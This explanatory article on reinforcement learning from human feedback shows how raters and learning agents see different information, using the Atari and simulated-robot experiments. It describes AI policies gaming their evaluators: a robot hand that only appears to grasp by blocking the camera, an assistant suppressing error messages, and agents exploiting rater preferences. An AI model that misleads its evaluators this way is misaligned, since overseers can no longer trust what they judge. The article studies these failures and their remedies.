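# When human evaluators and learning agents perceive different information about the same behavior

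## Who sees what when a learning agent is rated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does so that training can make high-scoring behavior more frequent. An arcade game's score provides such a formula, but chores like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg don't come with one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used those two chores to motivate a different approach, in which a person compares samples of behavior and a network learns to predict how that person would judge the rest. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which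 infers what people want from what they choose. By 2023, RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

The person rating a system and the system itself often receive quite different information about the same behavior, although the approach assumes they see the same thing. Someone rating a simulated robot watches a video, while the robot's controller uses joint angles and velocities. Someone rating a chatbot reads its answer but may never see the web pages the answer is based on.

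### The training loop

An agent acts in an environment step by step, using a policy that maps what it receives to actions. Training begins by running the policy in a game or simulator, which produces long recordings of what happened. Software cuts short clips from these recordings and shows them in pairs to a human rater. In the 2017 experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds. The rater could pick either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data.

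The next stage is the reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each moment of behavior. Training adjusts it until its numbers predict the rater's choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the sum of those numbers, and the rater judges new clips of the changed policy's behavior. Casper and colleagues describe the same stages for language models, with pairs of conversations in place of pairs of clips. Raters in the 2017 work gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Only the reward model's predictions guided the policy in the rest, so an error in the rater's judgment of the behavior, or in the reward model's prediction of that judgment, could affect far more behavior than anyone had watched.

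A choice between two clips is a single fact, and many such facts have to become numbers. The link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write R₁ for the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip and R₂ for the sum over the second. Then

$$P(\text{rater prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Suppose the sums are 2 and 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Sums of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the result depends only on the difference between the sums. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how likely one player is to beat the other.

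Fitting uses the formula in reverse. Training starts from the recorded choices and searches for rewards that make them probable. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the first clip and 1.31 if the rater picks the second, so the unexpected choice changes the network more.

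The formula accounts for what happened in each clip but not for how much of it the rater could see. A rater who overlooks a collision makes the same choice as one who sees it and thinks it harmless, so training changes the rewards the same way for both.

### State, observation and the three observers

The *state* of an environment is its full condition at one moment, including the parts nobody sees. An *observation* is the part or rendering of the state that a given party receives. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives the example of Atari 2600 games. The console's 128 bytes of memory describe the state of a game completely, but human players and game-playing networks get only the picture on the screen.

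*Partial observability* means that an observation does not determine which state produced it. A single frame of Pong, the table-tennis game, shows the ball's position but not its velocity, so the ball may be moving toward the paddle or away from it. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) call such game states "perceptually aliased". They gave their network the last four frames together, a technique called frame stacking. This would not help in Blackjack, because earlier frames do not show the dealer's hidden cards either.

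Partial observability can occur without blur or noise. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a mathematical study of RLHF with raters who see only part of what happens, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note that observations can be ambiguous even when they follow from the state by a fixed rule. This happens whenever two states yield the same observation.

The same environment can therefore be fully observable to one party and partially observable to another, and RLHF involves three parties: the policy, the reward model and the rater. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot from the 2017 experiments, shows how far apart they can stand. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the reference page for the current version, the policy receives 11 numbers (the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities) and returns three torques, the turning forces at the joints. A separate camera renders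 the video. What reaches whom varies with the task:

| Task | Policy | Reward model | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game (Atari, Christiano and colleagues) | The last four screen images, 84 by 84 pixels, with the score blacked out | The same four images | A video clip of about 1.7 seconds |
| Simulated robot (Hopper, Farama Foundation) | 11 numbers for position, angle and velocity | The same kind of numbers, plus the torques | A video clip of about 1.5 seconds |
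| Software assistant (Lang and colleagues) | The full state, including web pages and error messages | Sequences of full states | The visible output, without the pages or any suppressed errors |

In the game, all three parties work from pixels, but the four images span about a quarter of a second and the rater's clip lasts more than six times as long. With the robot, the formats have nothing in common. A person can estimate a joint angle from video but cannot read off a torque. Hopper's built-in score subtracts a small penalty for large torques. Christiano and colleagues removed such penalties from their robot tasks because a human supervisor does not see torques directly.

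The mathematics assumes that the software assistant's policy and reward model have access to the full state. Lang and colleagues illustrate the rater's side with ChatGPT, whose users give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the online content it reads. In practice, a reward model may also receive much less than the full state. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a chatbot whose reward model receives only the user's request and the response. In that case, the rater and the reward model lack different information.

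### Two directions of mismatch

One kind of mismatch arises when the rater lacks information about something the policy can affect. For example, an assistant that installs software can suppress an error message, and a user who sees no error may think the installation succeeded. Suppose a clip with a hidden failure deserves a summed reward of 0 but appears to deserve 2, while an honest clip deserves 1 and appears to deserve 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater with full information would prefer the failed clip 27% of the time. The actual rater, judging reasonably from what is on the screen, would prefer it 73% of the time.

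A policy can earn extra reward by concealing something from a rater only if it can affect that thing. If the rater cannot see the weather and the policy cannot change it, the policy cannot earn extra reward by concealing it. But a policy can make an error message disappear, and training will strengthen whatever behavior does so.

The opposite mismatch arises when the rater has information that the reward model lacks. The labels are then correct, but the model cannot represent the reason for them. In Pong, for example, a rater might watch moving clips and prefer the ones where the ball flies toward the opponent. A reward model that received single still images would have to give the same score whichever way the ball was moving. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, make the general point that two histories can end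 in the same observation but have different expected rewards, and that a reward model without memory cannot tell them apart. More labels would not help, because the network gives identical outputs for identical inputs whatever its weights. Christiano and colleagues had already suggested in a footnote that, in a partially observable environment, the reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations.

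In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) withheld from a reward model some of the features that the preferences depended on. The model put too much weight on the relevant features it still had and picked up accidental correlations with features irrelevant to the task.

The two mismatches have different warning signs and need different fixes. When a rater lacks information, a reward model can still learn the rater's choices perfectly well. Its accuracy on new comparisons looks excellent because the rater is missing the same information there, and collecting more comparisons only reinforces the wrong ranking. Either someone has to show the rater more, or the fitting has to account for what the rater believed about the unseen part.

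An uninformed reward model lacks information that the rater has. If nothing in the network's input correlates with that information, the rater's choices look partly random and accuracy drops, which at least alerts the engineers. If something does correlate, the network relies on it as a proxy and accuracy can stay high. Problems then start when reinforcement learning pushes the policy into situations where the proxy no longer matches the missing information. The natural repair is to give the reward model extra inputs, but this would not help when the rater lacks the information, as with the user who never saw the error message.

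The literature uses "partial observability" for both problems. Casper and colleagues use it for raters who do not see enough of the world to judge. Tien and colleagues, like Siththaranjan and colleagues, use it for a learner that does not receive the information that the preferences depend on.

### Careless raters and raters who disagree

Labels can also be wrong because a careless rater had the information but did not use it. Casper and colleagues blame fading attention, time pressure, and payment per example, which makes cutting corners profitable. Feedback can also be inconsistent with little sign of missing information. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected feedback from 50 evaluators on three games and found that the same person gave very different feedback on moments that looked nearly identical. What was on the screen does not explain the inconsistency, though memory of earlier play might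 explain some of it.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for such slips in their model by assuming that the rater answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% in the worked example to 71% and keeps the prediction from exceeding 95%, however large the gap in reward. Purely random error moves a preference toward 50% but not past it, whereas the hidden failure moved the preference from 27% to 73%.

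Random error still does harm. Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of imperfect rater, including one whose labels flip at random one time in ten, and found that noisy preferences left test accuracy high but made the resulting policies much worse. Carelessness is also harder to distinguish from missing information in practice than in theory. Contractors in the 2017 experiments spent three to five seconds on the average pair, and a rater in a hurry can miss what was plainly in the clip. Casper and colleagues regard this as effectively partial observability, regardless of what was on the screen.

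Raters who see everything and pay attention may still disagree because they want different things. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three language-model projects, some between pairs of raters and some between raters and researchers. Those figures alone cannot distinguish differences in values from lapses in attention. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case where people clearly have different needs. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

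Their theorem explains how the minority loses out. Standard fitting ranks each option by how often it wins comparisons, averaged over everything the reward model does not know. This amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ignores how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Suppose 80% of users are well-off, and grant information is worth 0 to them and 10 to the others, while the alternative is worth 1 to everybody. Grant information has the higher average value, 2 against 1, but it gets the lower reward because it loses 80% of the comparisons.

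Siththaranjan and colleagues group diverse preferences, noisy decisions and facts known only to the rater under the term *hidden context*, which covers anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The grouping makes sense for analyzing the reward model, since each of these can cause identical inputs to receive different labels. But it does not cover the suppressed error message. The true error had no influence on the user's label, so it is not hidden context, even though the label is wrong. Lang and colleagues accordingly present their work on uninformed raters as a complement to the analysis of hidden context.

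Experimenters can exclude carelessness and disagreement by using synthetic labels, which are comparisons that a program computes from a known score. They can then remove one piece of information and measure the effect, but synthetic labels don't capture how people actually judge. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study in which eight participants frequently gave different ratings to stretches of behavior with similar scores. A departure from the official score therefore does not prove that a rater missed anything, because the rater may care about something that the score leaves out. The same paper cites a review of research from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning algorithms had been tested with human participants other than their own authors.

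## Atari games and simulated robots: what the raters and the networks saw

Christiano and colleagues (2017) tried preference learning on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used nine Atari games and added recordings of an expert player for the policy to imitate.

Both teams also trained with synthetic labels computed from the official score, and the networks had the same inputs either way. So if human labels gave worse results, the difference had to come from the labels, whether from what raters could see, how carefully they looked, what they wanted, or how steadily they worked. Neither team designed its experiments to separate these causes, but the details they published make it partly possible.

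### The Atari screen in color and in gray

The Atari networks worked from a reduced version of the screen, following a method Mnih and colleagues used in 2013. Their software converted each color frame of 210 by 160 pixels to gray, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 and stacked the last four frames. Hausknecht and Stone considered 49 Atari games and could not identify one that remained partially observable with four frames, so the policy and the reward model had nearly all the information needed for playing the game.

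The reduction could still lose information. To save computing time, Mnih and colleagues gave their network only every fourth frame and repeated its last action during the skipped frames. In Space Invaders, the lasers blink at a rate that kept them out of every frame the network received, so the team switched to every third frame for that game. Christiano and colleagues kept the interval of four but took the higher value of each pixel across neighboring frames, which should preserve flickering objects.

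Christiano and colleagues removed other information on purpose. Atari games display the score, and a network that can read it doesn't need to learn what good play looks like, so they blacked out the score area in all seven games. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. The agent received no signal when it lost a life or a game ended, because those signals would have revealed something about the goal.

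A rater's clip covered 25 steps of four frames each, or about 1.7 seconds of play. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the rating screen, with two clips side by side above four answer buttons. The clips must have been in color, because the written instructions refer to a green paddle, an orange paddle and colored blocks. The networks received the same scenes in grayscale. Neither paper mentions whether the score was also blacked out in the raters' clips. Raters who could see the score could have compared the two clips' scores, but the instructions never mention the score and direct attention to events such as a ship being hit.

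Raters also brought knowledge that the networks lacked. Christiano and colleagues trained one policy to keep level with the other cars in Enduro instead of passing them, but changes in the background disrupted this behavior. A person knows that the weather is irrelevant to the task. *Learning from human preferences*, an independent reproduction of the work, avoided the problem by ending each race before the weather changed. It also showed the rater the latest full episode in a second window, alongside the paired clips.

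### Why the researchers deleted the torque penalty

The robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and producing video for the rater took a separate step. OpenAI later released *rl-teacher*, which its *Gathering human feedback* describes as an open-source version of the rating interface. Anyone running *rl-teacher* on a server without a display has to install a virtual display to produce clips for the human to judge.

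Hopper, the one-legged robot, shows what the video leaves out. According to the documentation of Gym, the toolkit that supplied these tasks, its standard reward has three parts. The robot earns a point for every step it stays alive, earns more for moving forward, and pays a penalty for large actions. The actions are its three torques, which the Farama Foundation lists as numbers between −1 and 1. With a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the torques and c for a fixed coefficient, the penalty at each step is

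$$c\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2)$$

Suppose the robot appears to move in the same way in two clips, but every torque has a size of 0.2 in clip A and 0.8 in clip B. This can happen because pushing a joint against its stop hardly moves it and rapid pushes in opposite directions largely cancel. The penalty per step is 0.12c in clip A and 1.92c in clip B, so four times the torque makes the penalty sixteen times larger.

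The two clips look equal to the rater, who clicks "tie". A tie enters the data as half a vote for each clip, so fitting pulls the two predicted sums together. A program that labels clips by their full score would always choose clip A, however small c is, because A has the higher total. The reward model receives the torques, so it could represent the penalty, but the human labels contain no information about it.

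Christiano and colleagues deleted the torque penalty because a score that includes it does not represent human preferences well. The remaining terms were functions of distances, positions and velocities, which a person can estimate from video. This made the comparison between human and synthetic labels fair, but it also meant that the robot results cannot show what happens when something invisible to the rater counts toward success. On a physical robot, large torques would still use energy and wear out motors, even if the score ignored them.

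An engineer could instead keep the penalty as a hand-written term and learn the rest of the reward from raters. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of structure, adding a correction learned from preferences to a term fixed in advance, such as a distance to a target or a formula written by a language model. A torque penalty could be the fixed term, but it might lose its effect because Cao and colleagues fit the Bradley–Terry formula to the whole sum. A tie between clips A and B would therefore train the correction to cancel the penalty, as far as the limits on the correction's size allow. This is an inference from their equations, not something they tested. To preserve the penalty, an engineer would have to add it after the fitting.

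The reward functions that people choose between can also contain terms hidden from them. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), seven volunteers compared reward functions by watching videos of robots trained with each one. For a humanoid robot, the function selected in the first round included penalties on force and actions. The volunteers could judge the resulting motion, but not whether those penalties had sensible weights.

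### "Only decide on events you actually witness"

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the clip in which better things happened, judging only by what they saw in it. Contractors were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and how many lives it had left. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat its play as average. If the clip might contain even one frame of the agent dying, they were to count that as definitely bad. Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes beforehand, because newcomers often cannot tell from short clips what a game is about.

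For the robots, the instructions described each goal in terms of what raters could see. Hopper's "center" was the joint nearest its pointed end. Raters looked first at whether the center moved to the right, and used its height to break near-ties.

The paper gives no reason for the rule about witnessed events, but the rule suits the reward model, which adds up rewards for the moments inside the clip. A rater who marked down a clip because they expected a crash just after it would be blaming the wrong moments. The rule doesn't help when the clip itself is misleading. A rater who follows it will credit a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports such a case from the same project.

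In the pendulum task, a moving cart balances a pole. Contractors could expect "a lot of" ties where the pendulum had fallen, and a lot of "can't tell" answers where it was off the side of the screen. The networks received variables from the simulator instead of the screen image, so they still had their usual input when the pendulum was out of view, and the policy went on collecting predicted reward.

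The paper does not examine the effect of discarding the "can't tell" pairs, so what follows is inference. The policy is also trained on moments when the pendulum is off screen, so the reward model has to assign them a reward. Without labels for those moments, it can only extrapolate from what raters judged on screen. The instructions did produce some labels, because they told raters to prefer a visible pendulum that had not fallen to one out of sight. Those pairs stayed in the data and would have lowered the reward for leaving the picture. But they would have lowered it equally for upright and fallen pendulums, because raters could not tell them apart off screen, and no labels would rank one off-screen clip against another.

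Discarding these pairs may also have wasted the raters' time. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and preferred to show raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Discarding an answer leaves the disagreement unresolved, so raters could keep seeing similar pairs.

A "can't tell" answer also does not reliably mean that something was hidden. Contractors rating Atari clips could give this answer when a clip was hard to evaluate, but they were told to keep such answers to a minimum unless they were truly confused. Some doubtful pairs therefore probably stayed in the data as ties or guesses. In *rl-teacher*, the same button also skips clips that have not loaded and show a blank screen.

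In the humanoid task of *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, a volunteer judged a robot's speed by how quickly it moved out of view, so leaving the picture could count in the robot's favor. The paper gives this as an example of the errors people may make when they evaluate from video.

### Human labels against synthetic labels

The experiments differed in size and in how often the researchers repeated them:

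| | Robots, Christiano and colleagues | Atari, Christiano and colleagues | Atari, Ibarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 | 6,800 or 3,400 |
| Runs with human labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs with synthetic labels | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Expert demonstrations | No | No | Yes |

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 synthetic labels did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which told raters to prefer an ant that was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for being upright, but it was less useful.

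These results suggest that a difference in format does little harm by itself. People watching video could train a controller that worked from joint angles, as long as they could see whether it succeeded. The evidence is limited, because each human result is a single run and one of the authors, not a contractor, did the rating for two of the eight tasks.

Raters could also teach behavior that had no score. The researchers taught Hopper to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which they made in less than an hour. OpenAI reports that writing a reward function for the same trick took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

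On Atari, human labels usually did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, often performing like a synthetic set with 40% fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons: raters made errors, contractors working on the same run were inconsistent with one another, and uneven working hours concentrated the labels around certain situations. Of these, only the errors could be related to what raters could see. In Enduro, human labels beat ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent acting at random rarely passes a car, so it has little success to learn from, while raters rewarded any progress toward passing one.

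Ibarz and colleagues found a similar pattern after 50 million steps of training. Human labels gave better results than synthetic ones only in Beamrider. In most games the results were similar, and in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge human labels gave clearly worse results.

Much later work uses no human raters in its main tests. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses the 2017 type of reward model on Hopper and three other simulated robots. Its raters are scripted, and noise alters 16% or 28% of the labels. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also use only synthetic labels, though a separate test uses crowd-sourced ones.

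### The failure on Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid of blocks and scores by changing their color. The 2017 agent eventually performed almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning when trained with synthetic labels, but it never learned to beat the first level with human labels. Leike and colleagues wrote in their announcement that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Q\*bert and Breakout.

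Raters saw the blocks change color, while the networks received only gray images. This difference doesn't explain the failure, because the networks succeeded with the same gray images when they learned from synthetic labels. The problem must have been in the human labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be because short clips of Q\*bert "can be confusing and difficult to evaluate", but they did not test this.

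The failure could also have other causes. It occurred in a single run, which may have been unlucky. Q\*bert scores also depended unusually heavily on the number of labels. Ibarz and colleagues compiled a table of scores from the 2017 method, in which the Q\*bert score falls from 13,000 with 5,500 labels to 5,000 with 3,300, while scores on Beamrider, Breakout and Pong do not fall. Labels that were worse for any reason, including carelessness, would probably have hurt Q\*bert more than those games.

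The 2018 experiment used clips of the same length, and human labels on Q\*bert did about as well as synthetic ones. Short clips may still have been a problem for the earlier agent, because the newer one also had expert demonstrations, which made a large difference in this game. With them, about 1,100 synthetic labels gave better results than 6,800 without them. The demonstrations could have made up for whatever the raters failed to convey.

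The reward models provide more direct evidence. Ibarz and colleagues plotted predicted reward against the true score over stretches of 25 steps, the length of a rater's clip, and over stretches of 1,000 steps. On the short stretches of Q\*bert, the model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions that the model trained on synthetic labels captured, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps, both models' predictions followed the true score well. The pattern was similar in Hero, an exploration game.

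A rater might fail to notice the second tile, or notice it and still consider the clips about equal. The plots fit either explanation. They also suggest that losing this information did so little damage because 1,000 steps contain 40 clips' worth of play, and a model that only distinguishes progress from no progress will still give more reward to an agent that makes progress more often.

### Mistakes, and raters who wanted something else

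Ibarz and colleagues estimated that 5% to 10% of the labels in their human experiments were mistaken. Their reward model kept the 2017 assumption that 10% of answers are random. Half of random answers are right, so this accounts for mistakes on about 5% of clear-cut pairs. To measure the effect of mistakes, the team added errors to synthetic labels. At the error rates seen in people, performance fell only a little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge.

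Points are rare in the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, so most pairs of clips contain none. When a rater errs on such a pair, they prefer one clip for no reason. If only 50 of 1,000 pairs included points and raters erred on 10% of all pairs, the data would contain 45 correct preferences and 95 baseless ones. In a game with frequent points, correct preferences would far outnumber baseless ones at the same error rate.

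Random errors only partly imitate the mistakes raters make when they regularly overlook certain events, because those mistakes all skew the ratings in the same direction. Ibarz and colleagues also do not explain how they distinguished mistakes from deliberate choices that went against the score.

That distinction matters for the three games where human labels did clearly worse. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent learned that it was sometimes worth dropping the ball, because play then restarted with an easy hit. The 2017 instructions may have encouraged the raters' preference, since their guide to Breakout begins with hitting the ball with the paddle. The raters could see where the ball went, so a sharper picture or a longer look would not have changed that preference, though it might have helped someone who could not count tiles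 in Q\*bert.

In Montezuma's Revenge, raters penalized deaths, which the official score does not, and the policy became passive. Both this difference in goals and a sensitivity to labeling errors contributed. Ibarz and colleagues also found that raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behavior. The raters' preference was reasonable, but less than two seconds of video can hardly show whether a direction leads anywhere, so limited information may also have contributed.

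Odd behavior can also arise with no human rater involved. In one of the 2017 tests on Pong, Christiano and colleagues trained the agent on synthetic labels, all collected at the beginning, from a program that knew the exact score. The agent sometimes avoided losing points without trying to win any, and the rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had received no labels for the situations the agent reached later.

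### A small shift in the black rectangle

The 2018 team also encountered a mismatch that didn't involve the raters. Their agent learned from an expert's recorded games and from its own play, and software blacked out the score in both. The blacked-out areas were accidentally slightly misaligned between the two, and the agent's scores dropped to zero in the games that relied heavily on demonstrations.

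A person would hardly notice such a shift, and it hid nothing important about the game. It probably mattered because of how the agent used the recordings. Part of the training taught the agent to score the expert's action above all others, but only on frames from the demonstrations. If those frames always differed slightly from the agent's own, the network could tie what it learned to that difference and fail to apply it during play. Ibarz and colleagues do not trace the mechanism, but they describe the algorithm as extremely sensitive to such small differences. They tried to make it more robust by adding noise and strengthening regularization, which discourages a network from fitting incidental details, but every attempt significantly hurt performance.

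## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

Raters in the 2017 project also made a systematic error, which OpenAI described in a few sentences and a short animation when it announced the method. Researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The team then added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

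OpenAI's post does not report how often the hand only appeared to grasp, how many people rated it, or how many comparisons they made. It also doesn't compare training with and without the lines, or give the rate of real grasps afterwards. The team wrote that it had "addressed this particular problem", so the lines presumably helped, but the post doesn't show how much. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behavior in machine learning, 16 of them newly told by the scientists involved. It quotes OpenAI's post on the grasping hand without adding any figures, so the case is good evidence that evaluators can be misled this way, but not of how often it happens.

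### Why one camera leaves depth open

A camera records the direction light comes from but not the distance it has traveled. In the simplest model, a point that lies X to the side of the camera's axis and Z in front of the camera lands on the image at

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

where f is a constant of the lens. Doubling both X and Z leaves u unchanged. All points along one line of sight therefore land on the same spot, and only the nearest is visible.

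The same proportion gives the width that a hand can hide. Suppose a hand 10 cm wide is 1 m from the camera. At 1.5 m, the lines of sight past its edges are 10 × 1.5 = 15 cm apart. The hand could therefore hide an object 8 cm wide half a meter behind it, with 3.5 cm to spare on either side. If the hand shifts a little, so that part of the object shows beside the fingers, the picture resembles a grasp.

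The image still contains some clues to depth. At 1.5 m, the 8 cm object looks as big as a 5.3 cm object would at 1 m, so a rater who knows its true size might find it suspiciously small. But this clue gets weaker as the gap between the hand and the object gets smaller. If the hand stops 5 cm short, the object looks only about 5% smaller than it would between the fingers, which is hard to notice in a short clip.

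An apparent grasp is also easier to reach than a real one. A real grasp requires the fingers to reach the right place in all three dimensions and then close, while an apparent one only requires the hand to be near the camera's line of sight to the object, at almost any distance in front of it. At half a meter from the camera, the same hand would cover a width of 30 cm, although it would look oddly large. A hand that moves at random will therefore produce apparent grasps far more often than real ones.

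### How training arrives at the false grasp

The agent starts with random actions, which occasionally bring the hand in front of the object. A rater who compares a clip of such a moment with one of the hand waving in empty space picks the apparent grasp. This is a sensible choice given what is on the screen. It might be sensible even if the rater suspects a gap between the hand and the object, because a hand near the object looks like progress.

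The reward model can distinguish the preferred clips by the hand's position on the line between the camera and the object. OpenAI did not specify the reward model's inputs for this task. If they were simulator variables, as in the team's other robot tasks, the model could have computed the distance between the hand and the object and rewarded only a real grasp. But raters approved of both real and apparent grasps, so their labels did not train the model to tell them apart.

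Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded positions more frequent in the next clips, and the raters approve them again. Comparing a real grasp with an apparent one could correct the error, but real grasps are rare at this stage and the two look alike on video.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, give a rule for which outcomes spread in this way. Many training methods penalize a policy for moving far from its starting point. Under such a penalty, the best policy reweights each outcome's starting probability by its reward r:

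$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}}\; e^{\,r/\beta}$$

A larger β means a stronger penalty. An outcome can become more common if it scores above the attempts it competes with, even if real success scores higher still. Suppose a hand starts with 2% real grasps, 8% apparent grasps and 90% plain misses, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and let β be 0.5. After training, real grasps rise to about 10% of attempts and apparent ones to 32%, while misses become less common.

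Luo and colleagues measured this pattern in a different failure. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several, using Robometer, a network that scores video frames against a written instruction. Before training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the team instead trained the same arm on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training.

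Robometer's error resembles the grasping case but differs in kind, because it confused one drawer with another rather than a distant object with a near one. It still shows how the problem can go unnoticed, since an engineer who watched only the success rate would have thought that training was going well. Luo and colleagues also used the rule to correctly predict which of three layouts would go wrong in a block-stacking task. Stacks of the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and did not rise in the other two.

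### Whether "deception" is the right word

OpenAI wrote of policies that "trick the evaluators". Dharna and colleagues write that optimization can lead a model to "deceptively shape what that person sees". One reason to use such words is that the behavior persisted because raters falsely believed the hand was grasping the object. If they had seen the gap, they would have preferred other clips, and training would have moved the hand elsewhere. Clumsiness alone would not keep bringing the hand back to the line of sight. A word for behavior that persists because it misleads someone is useful, and we can use it without settling what goes on inside the network. Lang and colleagues later defined deceptive inflation formally, and their definition likewise refers to raters' estimates, not motives.

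In ordinary speech, however, deceiving people means trying to make them believe something false, which requires some idea of what they believe. Nothing in the steps above requires the policy to represent a rater, a camera or a belief. Some hand positions earned more reward than others, and training made those positions more common. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about agents playing the dungeon game NetHack, which collected points on the early levels instead of pursuing the game's goal. They write that those agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

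Moving the camera would help show whether the policy had learned only a set of positions or something about being watched. If it had learned only positions, it would keep placing the hand on the old line of sight, and the new view would reveal the gap between the hand and the object. If a policy with access to the camera's position also blocked the new view without further training, it would have learned something about being watched. OpenAI reported no such test. On the published evidence, "deception" fairly describes the effect on the raters but is too strong a word for what the policy learned. The word matters in practice because someone who assumes an intention may look for a hidden plan in the network, whereas OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the image the raters saw.

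### Lines, cameras, contact and lifting

The white lines are one of several ways to give a judge the missing information:

| Remedy | What it reveals | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Depth cues, such as lines in the scene | Whether hand and object are at the same distance | Whether the fingers have closed on the object |
| A second camera from the side | A gap along the first camera's line of sight | Contact that the fingers hide from both cameras |
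| Contact or force readings | Whether something presses against the fingers | Which object it is, and whether the grip will last |
| Lifting or shaking the object | Whether the object moves with the hand | Whether the hand grips the object or has merely scooped it up |

Lines are very easy to add in a simulator, but on a physical robot someone would have to paint them or compute them from depth measurements. They also help only raters who pay attention to them.

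How much a second camera reveals depends on the angle between its line of sight and the first camera's. At 90 degrees, a 5 cm gap in depth appears as a 5 cm sideways gap. At 10 degrees, it appears as less than 1 cm. The second camera also can't show gaps along its own line of sight. *InSight* (Wang, Osterberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that teaches a robot arm new movements and checks the arm's progress with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in words. The model uses a side view and a downward view from the robot's wrist to decide whether the gripper has reached an object. According to the written prompt, objects can seem close from above despite a large vertical gap, so the model must always judge height from the side view and treat any visible gap there as a sign that the step is unfinished.

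This is the same ambiguity as in 2017, but with the view rotated by 90 degrees. The remedy is a sentence about which picture to trust, and it covers only single steps. To decide whether the whole task succeeded, the model compares before and after images from one fixed camera. Attempts that pass this check become training data, so a false success could teach the robot a faulty movement. For the final results on the physical arm, Wang and colleagues had a person judge success.

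More views help on average. For *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to detect failed robot actions. Its accuracy on executed steps was 0.72 with one view and 0.83 with several, but only 0.74 when the researchers pasted the several views into a single grid instead of giving the model each image separately.

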